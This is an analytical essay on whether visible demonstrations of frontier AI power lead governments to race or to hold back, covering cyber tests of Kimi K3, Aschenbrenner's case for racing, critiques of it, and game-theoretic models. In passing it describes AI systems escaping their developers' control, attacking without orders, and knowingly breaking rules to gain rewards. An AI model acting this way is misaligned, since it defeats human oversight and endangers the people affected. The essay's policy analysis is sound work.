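# Does Visible AI Power Lead Governments to Race or to Hold Back?

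## What it means for AI power to become visible

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these systems. Governments learn what the systems can do largely from the outside, through company reports, tests by state bodies, products on sale, and sometimes accidents. A capability demonstration is any test, release, report or incident that shows outsiders what an AI system can do. A government that sees an alarming demonstration may conclude that nobody should build further, or that it must have the system before a rival does. Evidence of danger tends to be evidence of power as well, so people who hope it will slow AI down have reason to ask which conclusion governments usually reach.

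Suppose a company shows a group of officials an AI system that can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. The interior minister and the head of the intelligence service both understand the test, but they respond in opposite ways. The minister, who has hospitals and power stations to protect, wants the work stopped. The intelligence head wants the system this year, because companies in a rival state are some months behind and will soon have the same thing.

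Real tests already partly resemble this one. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. They gave Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the most cyber-capable American models reached step 28.5 on average. The simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route in, so the result is more relevant to small, weakly defended firms than to a defence ministry.

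### The terms

The officials' meeting reflects a change in salience, which is how much attention and weight officials and the public give to AI's power or danger. The system had the same abilities a week earlier, when AI was a matter for the science ministry and came up twice a year. Now the head of government asks about it every morning. That attention could lead the government either to race or to hold back.

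Racing means speeding up development, or refusing to slow it, to be ahead of a rival. The intelligence chief who doubles the computing budget to arrive first is racing, and so is a government that drops a planned slowdown because the other side has not announced one. Restraint is any deliberate limit on the pace of frontier AI development, from slowing to a full halt. A one-year ban on training larger systems would be an example. In a unilateral halt, one state stops while its rivals remain free to continue, as when the interior minister closes the project while the rival's laboratories carry on. In a coordinated stop, rival states stop or slow together under terms each can check. Both might cap the size of training runs, for instance, and let the other side's inspectors read the electricity meters at the data centres. This checking, called verification, distinguishes a coordinated stop from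 an exchange of promises without checks. In the American debate of 2026, slowing the frontier is commonly called "pacing", and the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes a call for a "verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing".

The other terms come from security studies. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, as a state would if its AI could disable every other country's weapons before they were fired. Whether AI could ever provide such a lead is disputed. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not give a state a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. He reasons that the attacker could never rehearse the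 actual strike, and that the defender could use decoys, randomised movements and disconnected networks.

Securitisation is the political process by which people come to treat an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. AI is securitised when responsibility for it moves from the trade ministry to the national security council and the government takes over a laboratory under emergency powers, without the debate it would hold over an ordinary industrial policy.

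A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe and lead it to respond in kind. Robert Jervis defined the term along these lines in 1978, and Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, thinks it accurately describes military competition in AI. In the officials' case, one government builds the system to find holes in its own networks. The rival cannot tell this from preparation for an attack, because the same system could find holes in the rival's networks, so the rival builds one too.

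### Three messages from one demonstration

An official may conclude from the break-in test that the AI system is a source of useful power. The same skill that opens a network can repair one, and the system can probably also write software and do research. The official would then want to acquire it by paying for it, clearing permits for data centres and putting it to work in the ministries. History gives officials some reason to regard a late start as a danger in itself. Scharre recalls that China's share of world manufacturing output fell from roughly a third in 1790 to six per cent in 1900, after European countries had industrialised first, and that by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the world's land surface.

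Another official may see AI as dangerous because an enemy could hold it. The policy is then to keep the system from enemies and defend against its use, through export controls, guards against theft and faster repair of vulnerable software. The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, gave a warning of this type in April 2026. According to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), the alliance warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months away, not years.

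Much then depends on which enemy the official has in mind. If it is a rival state, a halt at home does not remove the threat and may increase it. If it is a criminal gang or a terrorist group, the rival state faces the same enemy, so the two governments have a reason to work together to limit access. Fearon thinks the spread of destructive means to small groups is the more serious danger. The Kimi K3 assessment could heighten either fear. The testers found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations, and within days Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone with suitable hardware run it.

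A demonstration may also show that a system's own developers cannot control it. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and cannot be reliably stopped. The agent incidents of summer 2026 made this fear concrete for many officials. Being first does not protect a country from this danger, because the danger begins in the leader's own laboratory. A state that halts alone removes only the risk from its own systems. The appropriate policy is for all countries to slow down until developers know how to control such systems, but rivalry makes that harder. Miles Brundage, in the RAND collection, argues that fierce competition already gives companies and countries an incentive to cut corners on safety.

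Small details of a test determine whether its result is evidence about misuse or about control. The British and American testers concluded that Kimi K3 can attack weakly defended systems by itself "when directed to do so", which is evidence about misuse. If the model had left the simulated network without being asked and attacked a real company, the same level of skill would have been evidence about control, and the interior minister would have had by far the stronger case.

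### Who sees it

Officials who learn of a system in a closed briefing can act before outsiders know it exists. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American developers, often keep their most capable models inside the company for months before release, so briefed officials may also learn of coming capabilities earlier than outsiders do. Governments can fund AI or limit it in secret equally easily, but limits do little to reassure a rival who cannot see them.

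The public learns of AI power later, from products and accidents, and acts through elections, legislatures and the press. It can push for rules but has little influence over a classified programme it has never heard of.

When AI power becomes visible, a rival state learns that the capability is possible and estimates how close the other side is to it. That estimate can drive policy even if it is wrong. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whatever its real state. A government that fears its rival is about to neutralise its weapons may strike even if neutralising them is technically impossible. Sarah Kreps has a similar worry and concludes that more openness would help. In her account, the risk lies in a long period when neither side knows what the other has, and a fast, transparent race could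 be safer than a slow, obscure one. Brundage disagrees and regards the speed itself as the hazard.

Visible power and actual power can differ widely. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, it reported scores about level with those of American systems two months old. CAISI (2026) ran its own tests, some using non-public material, and found the model level with an American system eight months old. A minister who read only DeepSeek's report would have thought the race was much closer than CAISI's tests indicated.

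Most measures put the United States ahead by months. Epoch AI, a research group that scores models on a common index, found in data to December 2025 that every frontier model since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. By October 2026, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put top Chinese models 3 per cent behind on benchmark scores, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). But in late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap might widen to nine months.

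If the Americans slowed down, their lead would not necessarily shrink at the same rate. Chinese laboratories benefit from following closely because they train on the output of American models, a practice known as distillation, and buy the same training data later at a lower price. ChinaTalk estimates that without such help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. That figure depends on a series of rough assumptions about computing power, but it does mean today's gap is a poor guide to how much of their lead the Americans would lose by slowing down.

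### In what sense it is a race

Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, objects to the phrase "AI arms race". He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which an arms race is simultaneous, abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more states, caused by their rivalry and not by domestic politics. The states must also be roughly comparable and closely entangled in their defence policies. Defence spending normally grows by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10 per cent and can reach 20 or 25. In Scharre's view, the United States and China are arguably comparable and entangled enough, but their spending does not meet the definition. One estimate put American defence spending on AI research at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. Including private investment would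 raise the total but further weaken the case for calling it an arms race, since most of that money does not go into weapons. He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile.

The budget figure is old, and a current one might be different. The rest of the objection stands, but it is compatible with the definition of racing above, which concerns pace and motive. A government can race without buying weapons, by telling a company not to wait. Scharre accepts that nations may well be in a "technology race", and he worries that the belief in a race will lead armed forces to field systems before they have tested them.

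A government can also race towards a goal that its rival does not share. In April 2026, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI to use rather than to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals people across most kinds of work (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). If he is right, Washington could be racing hard towards a goal that Beijing is not pursuing.

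### What counts as racing, and what counts as restraint

Governments sometimes state the motive openly. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* recounts that the White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race" and that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said "every month counts" with a lead of only six to nine months. Such statements commit a government to little, so actions that require it to give something up are better evidence. Examples include increasing the budget for frontier development, relaxing a safety rule because it takes too long, and starting a state project to build the system directly.

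Export controls are consistent with either racing or holding back. In 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on how data centres rent computing capacity to Chinese firms, and Tom's Hardware cites a report that one of those firms, Zhipu, had postponed releases as a result. Such controls protect a lead, but a government that wanted room to slow down safely would impose them too, so its aim has to be judged by what it does with the months it gains.

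Haste alone is weak evidence that a government is racing a rival. Scharre describes the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft whose developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. The effect later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not competition with a rival. Timing also matters, because a demonstration cannot have caused a policy that was already under way. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a national AI plan, and notes that some who promote the story want government contracts or looser regulation. The useful evidence is a government changing course after a demonstration and giving the rival as its reason.

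The signs of restraint are delayed development, binding limits on what companies may train, and agreements that rivals can verify. Statements of support do not count. By October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all backed some kind of slowdown, but neither Washington nor Beijing seemed willing to follow, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026).

Testing rules can look like restraint without slowing AI development. A law may require a company to examine a model for six months before selling it, while the company uses those months to train the next one. ChinaTalk does not call this pacing, because capabilities grow as fast as before. The same law would be restraint if it forbade the next training run until the current model had passed. A crisis hotline is even less of a limit. It lets one government assure another that a runaway system was an accident and not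 an attack, which could prevent a war, but both can keep building at full speed while they talk.

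## The argument that visible power leads to racing, and the reply from the same premises

The claim that alarming demonstrations usually lead governments to race rests on four steps.

1. A capability demonstration makes a decisive strategic advantage believable. Officials who had dismissed world-changing AI as science fiction now have a test result on the desk, and they start to wonder what the next system will do.
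2. The officials assume that the rival sees the same thing and draws the same conclusion.
3. They name the rival, and not the AI, as the threat. A state has spies, budgets and war plans for dealing with a hostile power, and almost nothing for dealing with a machine that disobeys its makers.
4. A halt then looks like unilateral disarmament. The state that stops gives up a decisive weapon, and the rival, which has not stopped, gets it.

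The argument that visible power leads to racing doesn't require anyone to doubt that AI is dangerous. A more frightening demonstration even strengthens it, since whatever makes a system look more dangerous tends to make it look more decisive. But the argument relies on two guesses about people that don't follow from the test result, namely that the rival has noticed and that officials will fear the rival more than the AI.

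### Aschenbrenner's case for racing

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the United States must be the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. He holds this view even though he accepts that superintelligence could be disastrous. Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control such systems. According to course notes from Aalborg University, OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he raised security concerns. He later founded an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion.

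Aschenbrenner starts with the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's beat the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks AI that automates research could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years would give as large an advantage as the coalition had. If AI systems began to improve themselves quickly, a lead of a few months might be enough. He expects the advantage to hold even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors. Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike apply to this claim about nuclear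 weapons.

Aschenbrenner expects the Chinese leadership to recognize the importance of AGI when it sees the same signs as the American government: AI starting to do the work of software engineers, AI companies reaching valuations of $10 trillion, and computing clusters costing $1 trillion. He thinks China could then catch up, because it had added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total, and American laboratories guarded their secrets so badly that Chinese spies could take what they needed.

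Aschenbrenner (2024) still calls the control of AI much smarter than people an unsolved technical problem and writes that failure "could easily be catastrophic". He thinks developers might have to slow down for six months at the most critical point. Yet he finds a safety treaty "fanciful". Two governments that take AI seriously enough to fear it will also understand that a few months' delay could leave them behind for good, so the same belief that would lead them to negotiate also gives each a reason to cheat.

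He supports this with a comparison to arms control. The American-Soviet agreements of the 1980s left both sides with thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building some more would have gained little. An agreement to have no warheads would be far less stable, because a secret crash programme could give one side total dominance. He thinks a ban on superintelligence would resemble an agreement to have no warheads. This is the reasoning behind the phrase "unilateral disarmament", though he does not use it in the chapter.

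He proposes instead that the democracies build a lead and then use part of it to work on safety. They would have time to stop and fix problems if the lead were two years, but no margin if it were two months. Once their victory was certain, they could offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting their rules. The American lead in 2026 is still a matter of months, much closer to the situation he fears than to the one he recommends.

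### The valley of doom

Aschenbrenner wants the American government to wake up to AGI, while Gideon Futerman, an Oxford researcher, worries about a government that wakes up only partway. In 2025 he described an "AGI awakeness valley of doom", a curve that relates a government's awareness of AGI to how safe the world is. On this curve, safety is middling when officials pay little attention, falls as they begin to grasp how much power AGI might bring, and is highest when they fully understand the threat. The most dangerous stretch comes shortly before the safest point, when governments already take AGI very seriously.

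Futerman uses "awake" to mean that officials know superintelligence is possible, give it high priority, understand the strategic advantage it might bring, and see a threat to survival from some source. He admits that the idea is confused. The curve is a drawing of what he expects and isn't based on data. A government could easily be awake in one of these senses but not another. His argument depends most on whether officials think the threat is the AI or China.

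Futerman sees three routes to a slowdown. In one, general worries can slow AI while officials still know little about superintelligence. Voters who fear for their jobs, their privacy or their children form a coalition, and politicians respond with rules that restrict companies. Public unease slowed human gene editing, nuclear power and, in Europe, genetically modified crops. The coalition may fail because its members object to AI products rather than AI development, so companies keep building stronger systems internally. It may also lose to national security, which tends to override domestic concerns, as it overrode civil liberties during the war on terror.

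Safety campaigners usually picture governments holding back because they fear the AI itself. This fear can lead to modest measures when awareness is low, as when Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, or to ambitious ones when a president becomes seriously frightened. It fails to produce restraint if officials have learned to see China as the threat to the nation's survival, because racing then seems an obvious way to counter that threat. Futerman thought that even looser talk of a technology race had already made people in Washington reluctant to discuss slowing down.

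A government can also slow down for national security reasons, if its officials conclude that superintelligence in anyone's hands, including their own, would endanger the country. They could then negotiate limits with the rival, or both sides could threaten to sabotage any project that goes too far. This restraint would end if officials believed they could put their own data centres beyond the rival's reach, for instance under a mountain, and carry on building.

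In the valley, arguments about national survival outweigh general worries, and officials do not yet fear the AI more than the rival, so only the national security route remains. Campaigners then face a difficult decision about whether to draw the government's attention to AI at all. Futerman thinks it depends on their chances of getting the government through the valley, and on whether an inattentive government would have been safe enough.

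### Which shocks cause a backlash

A warning shot is an event, short of catastrophe, that could persuade people that AI development is dangerous. Futerman thinks one could reverse the politics of AI within days, but only if the public blamed the AI and not terrorists, China or careless users. In 2026 a group of researchers who support an immediate halt to frontier AI assessed the likely candidates in more detail against eight criteria. The event has to be likely, and it has to come early enough for governments to act. It has to be visceral, and it has to be sudden and unexpected, or people will gradually get used to it. People have to attribute it to AI, whether or not they are right. A workable policy has to be ready, with people in a position to push it. And the event has to cause a backlash against further AI development, not enthusiasm for it.

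Military events that show AI's power are unlikely to cause a backlash against it. The American armed forces have used the Maven Smart System, which applies AI to surveillance and targeting, for several years, and an estimated 80,000 personnel now use it. Language models made targeting about five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Commanders who see such results want more of the technology, and if a rival caught up, they would want it sooner.

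A public that sees armed robots destroyed in place of soldiers will probably ask its own army to buy some, even though visceral footage of machines hunting people might seem more likely to prompt restraint. In April 2026 Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines, and the news caused no global outcry. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with cutting casualties by up to 30 per cent.

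Cyberattacks do better on several of the criteria. In 2021 a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States, caused shortages and panic buying and drew in the White House. Investigators could probably trace a similar attack to AI easily, since autonomous systems leave signs such as code changes at inhuman speed. But the usual response is to buy AI for defence. After Anthropic disrupted a hacking operation that used its Claude model in 2025, it argued that the abilities that help attackers also make Claude crucial for defenders. If a hostile state carried out the attack during a crisis, the public would direct its anger at that state. The researchers allow, however, that if the disruption lasted long enough, people might stop believing that AI defences could keep up, and turn against the technology itself.

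Similar problems would arise if someone created a pandemic with AI's help. Investigators might never establish what part AI played, and governments would want to use AI to find treatments faster.

All these grades are judgements made in support of the argument that nobody should wait for a warning shot, so a gloomy result suited that argument. The grading also leaves some important events for later work, including mass job losses and AI systems that escape control and act on their own. These may be the most likely to cause a backlash. For example, when an AI system breaks into a company without any human order, there is no enemy state to blame.

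### Why a race may defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) answer the argument for racing by granting its premises. They assume, without defending either assumption, that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and care above all about their own survival. They argue that anyone who holds both assumptions should be afraid to race, because the winner would have to avoid three dangers in turn: war, loss of control, and the end of its own system of government.

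The danger of war arises before anyone has won the race. If superintelligence would cancel China's or Russia's nuclear deterrent, an unfinished American project already threatens their survival, and they have a reason to attack data centres and chip factories before it is finished. They might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons, gambling that the United States would not reply with nuclear ones. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk. Its rivals might not have realised what superintelligence means, but then it would have nobody to race. It might keep the project secret, but the buildings, electricity use and movements of researchers would be hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, which implies a race so close that nobody has time for safety. Good security does not help much either, because preventing rivals from keeping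 pace by stealing the results gives them more reason to use force.

Their treatment of the unaware rival seems too quick. A state may race against an unaware rival because it expects the rival to become aware in two years, and a head start is easiest to build before then. The threat of war is also open to doubt. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also oppose racing, but they find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed state over apparently harmless work in data centres. They expect leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they lack concrete evidence. A convincing demonstration would supply that evidence, so visible power makes the prize look real but also makes preventive war more likely.

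Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general, but they argue that it is more likely, and worse, in the world that the case for racing assumes. Superintelligence gives one state a decisive advantage only if capabilities jump suddenly, since rivals could match or interrupt a gradual rise. A sudden jump also leaves the least time to develop methods of control, and methods that work on weaker systems may fail on much stronger ones. A race adds to the problem by drawing people and money away from control research. Loss of control would also do more harm in this world, because a system that can overwhelm every other army can overwhelm its owner's army too.

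Supporters of racing answer that safety researchers need powerful systems to study, and perhaps to help with the work, so faster development also speeds up progress on safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reply in *Against racing to AGI* that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Much safety research also consists of tests that warn when a system has become too dangerous, and a warning is of little use to a developer who cannot risk stopping. Even if researchers succeeded completely at making AI obedient, four of the five catastrophic risks the paper lists would remain: someone using obedient AI to seize power, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of control from people to machines.

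The last danger in *The Manhattan Trap* arises inside the winning country. An AI system that lets one state dominate others also lets the few people who control it dominate their fellow citizens, and would make a coup far more likely to succeed. If the government built it quickly and secretly, Congress and the public would have little say over it. The United States might therefore win a race it entered to protect liberal democracy and lose that democracy as a result. That should worry American voters, but it may not restrain the officials who would hold the power. Chinese leaders would have a similar reason to hold back only if they feared that a rival inside the regime might seize the project.

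Katzke and Futerman infer from these dangers that each state would rather hold back than race if it trusts the other to do the same. This claim depends on how each state values the possible outcomes. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states should set up a verification regime and agree not to build superintelligence.

### Whether racing creates the race

The case for racing assumes that the other side is racing or soon will be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify this as one of its four main premises. The others are that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage, and that a nation's security depends on who controls it. They take no position on what a state should do if its opponent is certain to race regardless, but they deny that any real opponent is like that.

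One state's decision to race suggests to the other that the prize is real and that the racing state does not intend to share it. The second government now has more to fear from waiting and less hope of mutual restraint, so it starts to race as well, which seems to prove the first government right. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an earlier essay by Futerman, makes the same complaint about Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, that its description of a dangerous world helps to bring that world about. The essay draws on the late Nathan Sears's research into how twentieth-century governments handled threats to humanity.

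In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models had open weights. Rendall and colleagues took a similar view of China in October 2026, writing that Beijing was not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it meant to reach superintelligence first. American policy was inconsistent, since Washington had repeatedly loosened its export controls and allowed some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China. Rendall and colleagues still worry that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race becomes widely accepted.

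This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Aschenbrenner claimed that China would start racing at full speed once AI became impressive enough, not that it was already doing so. The two sides disagree about what would make China race. If AI's own progress would, American restraint won't prevent it, although it might persuade China that a deal is possible. If American behaviour would, American speeches about winning make a race more likely. China's apparent lack of interest so far is consistent with either account, and also with a secret programme. A clearer test would come if the United States responded to a public demonstration of AI's power with restraint and China raced anyway.

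Rendall and colleagues also question the plan to build a lead and then use it to work on safety. The plan assumes that the United States can reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and can then either frighten Beijing into accepting its rules or disarm it without intolerable losses. It also assumes that an American government with a lead would want to use it this way. They point out that the Trump administration has declared its aim of "global AI dominance" while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would follow instructions. This objection is the most damaging, because Aschenbrenner's whole answer to the danger depends on the leading country choosing to slow down.

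### A fragile argument for restraint

The critics have a similar weakness. Futerman, who helped build the national-security case for restraint, admits that it is fragile. It depends on officials accepting three disputed claims: that superintelligence would be decisive, that a rival would sooner risk war than let someone else have it, and that spies and satellites would find any hidden project. If officials suspect that China has a secret or well-protected data centre, they may decide that no agreement can hold it back. By then the campaigners will have convinced them that superintelligence will determine who rules the world, which is the strongest reason to race.

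Under a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, rival states would keep each other from building superintelligence by threatening to disable any project that came close. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could gain time but doubt that it could last. Sabotage can destroy a large data centre, but it cannot stop researchers from finding ways to train the same system on less hardware. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks also became difficult, states could threaten only missile strikes, and one side might launch them because of a false report.

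A shared fear of terrorists is no more reliable as a reason for governments to hold back. Futerman expects that fear to lead many officials to conclude that the only defence against a bad actor with AI is a good actor with better AI.

### How well the disarmament analogy fits

The analogy fits well if the United States stops for good while China carries on, and superintelligence turns out to be controllable and decisive, since the halt would then give China the victory. It fits a short halt less well, because a state with a seven-month lead could pause for three months and stay ahead, provided its rival did not speed up in the meantime. Aschenbrenner's own plan includes such a pause, as does Dario Amodei's proposal to slow down while ahead.

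In a coordinated stop, both sides keep their nuclear weapons and the AI they already have, and give up something that neither has yet built, so neither disarms relative to the other. The objection is then that a state might cheat, not that stopping would leave it weaker, and cheating is the concern behind Aschenbrenner's comparison with a world of no warheads. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could catch a cheat, because a project to build superintelligence would need enormous data centres that satellites can see and that differ from those used for most civilian AI. They also think the checks need not be perfect, because a state that fears war and loss of control has little wish to cheat unless it believes the other side is cheating.

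That second argument will not persuade anyone who thinks the rival is reckless or believes it can control what it builds. The argument about data centres is better, but it may become weaker over time. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that training would be harder to detect if developers learned to spread it across many sites or do it with much less computing power. A coordinated stop differs from unilateral disarmament, but it may still become less secure each year.

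The analogy also assumes that the state would be giving up a weapon it could control. A missile stays in its silo until someone launches it, but much of superintelligence's military value would come from its ability to act without human direction. If its makers could not control it, a state that declined to build it would lose no weapon and would avoid a danger on its own territory. Researchers do not know whether its makers could control it. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They add that current systems already knowingly break rules to get the rewards that their training taught them to seek.

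A worked example in *The Manhattan Trap* shows how much the decision depends on these odds. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they don't. They consider the two outcomes equally bad, because a Chinese project would end in either Chinese dominance or a loss of control. A government that cares only about its own survival would therefore build the system, even though doing so puts all of humanity at risk. It would decide against building if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 per cent, or if evidence raised the chance of losing control to 30 per cent. A demonstration could change either estimate, depending on whether officials saw an AI system win or disobey.

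### What the two sides share

Aschenbrenner and his critics both accept, at least for the sake of argument, that superintelligence may arrive soon, that it could give one state a decisive advantage, and that it could escape control. They also agree that a close race is the most dangerous way to build it. They disagree about whether a state's choice to race or hold back affects its rival's choice, whether a ban can be policed, and whether the winner of a race would stop to make its system safe.

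The premise of a decisive advantage has critics, and people do not always mean the same thing by the term. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* recounts that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced it, meant an advantage large enough to achieve "complete world domination". Amodei has written of "robust military superiority", which a state can want without believing that a single winner will rule the world. Katzke and Futerman's reply has its full force only against Bostrom's stronger idea.

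IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives the main reason to believe the stronger version, which is that once a developer automates AI research, each improved system helps build the next, so a small lead may grow rapidly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less sure, because a leader may need to be many generations ahead rather than one, and rivals can close the gap by copying or stealing its models. They add that if AI did improve itself that fast, humans might lose control of it before any state could use the advantage. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even a state with extraordinary new weapons would still face the old difficulty of turning military strength into the political results it wants.

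If the doubters are right, that weakens the case for restraint more than the case for racing. A rival would be much less likely to start a war over an ordinary technological lead, and a machine that could not defeat every army would be a smaller threat to its owner. Governments would still have the usual economic and military reasons to want to be ahead. Futerman finds it hard to see how a government set on winning would be persuaded to slow down on security grounds if it did not expect the winner to gain a decisive advantage.

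## What models of strategic choice predict

Katzke and Futerman think each state would rather hold back than race if it trusted the other to do the same, while Aschenbrenner expects both to cheat. Either could be right, depending on how strongly each state wants to win and to avoid losing or catastrophe. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows which preferences lead to which behaviour, but not which preferences officials in Washington or Beijing hold.

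### A worked game

The game below and its numbers are invented for illustration. Two states each choose once whether to race or to hold, without knowing the other's choice. A state gains W if it wins, loses L if its rival wins, and loses C in a catastrophe, which harms both states equally. The probability of catastrophe is q if only one state races and p if both do.

If both states hold back, each gets 0. A state that races alone wins but may cause a catastrophe, so it gets W − qC on average. Its rival loses and faces the same risk, so it gets −L − qC. If both race, each wins half the time and gets (W − L)/2 − pC on average.

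A state that expects its rival to hold should race if W − qC is above zero:

W > qC

A state that expects its rival to race compares (W − L)/2 − pC with −L − qC. Moving L to one side and the risks to the other shows that it should race if:

(W + L)/2 > (p − q)C

With C set at 100, four sets of values give these results:

| W and L | q | p | Racing alone | Holding alone | Both racing | Better choice |
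|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 5 | −15 | −10 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.28 | −10 | −30 | −28 | Do what the rival does |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | −20 | −40 | −45 | Hold, whatever the rival does |
| 30 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 10 | −50 | −28 | Race, whatever the rival does |

With risks of 5 and 10 per cent, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and each gets −10, although each would get 0 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

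If the risk is 20 per cent when one state races and 28 per cent when both do, racing against a state that holds is a mistake, because the expected damage of 20 exceeds the prize of 10. A state that expects its rival to race still does slightly better by racing, since it loses 28 rather than 30. This is a coordination game, in which holding together and racing together are both stable. Holding takes little trust here, because a state loses only 2 by wrongly holding but 10 by wrongly racing. It should therefore hold if it sees more than a one-in-six chance that its rival will.

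With risks of 30 and 45 per cent, a state does better by holding back, even if it is certain its rival is racing. This is the only one of the four cases in which a unilateral halt makes sense.

In the bottom row, the risks stay at 20 and 28 per cent but the stakes triple, and racing is again the better choice whatever the rival does. If two states were both holding back and a demonstration made the prize look three times as large, both would start racing, even though AI had become no safer.

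Visible power raises W and L, and visible loss of control raises q and p. A single demonstration can do both, and the result depends on which estimates it moves more. If the rival holds, the whole risk q counts as a reason to hold, but if the rival races, only the added risk p − q counts, because the rival has already created the rest. Evidence that one reckless project could ruin everybody may therefore do little to stop a second project. If q and p were both 50 per cent, each state would strongly prefer that both hold, but would still race if it thought the other was racing.

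### When one racer brings the whole risk

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a deliberately neutral model for RAND, in which p and q are equal. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that diverts resources from reducing risk. The model assumes that exactly one of them will build AGI, so neither can choose a halt. The country that builds it gets A, the other gets a smaller amount B, and both incur a shared loss c if either accelerated.

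If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore gains a country (0.5 − x)(A − B), minus the shared cost c. For example, if accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from a half to three quarters, caution is the better response to a cautious rival only when the shared cost exceeds a quarter of the difference between first and second place. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the cost is below that threshold and a coordination game if it is above.

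No value of c makes caution the better choice against a rival that accelerates, because the rival has already imposed the whole cost on both states. This result depends on the assumption that one racer is enough to create the full danger, which Abraham and colleagues list among the model's limits. If each project instead carried its own independent 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, two projects would carry a 36 per cent chance between them, and in the worked game with stakes of 10, each state would hold back regardless of what the other did. Stopping alone therefore makes a state safer if every large project can go wrong by itself, but does little if the danger comes from whichever system crosses some threshold first.

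In a second version of the RAND model, the countries choose again and again until AGI arrives, and they earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Write n for the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, and r for the extra return a country earns in that round by staying cautious alongside its rival instead of accelerating alone. Mutual caution is then stable if:

((1 − n)/n) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < r

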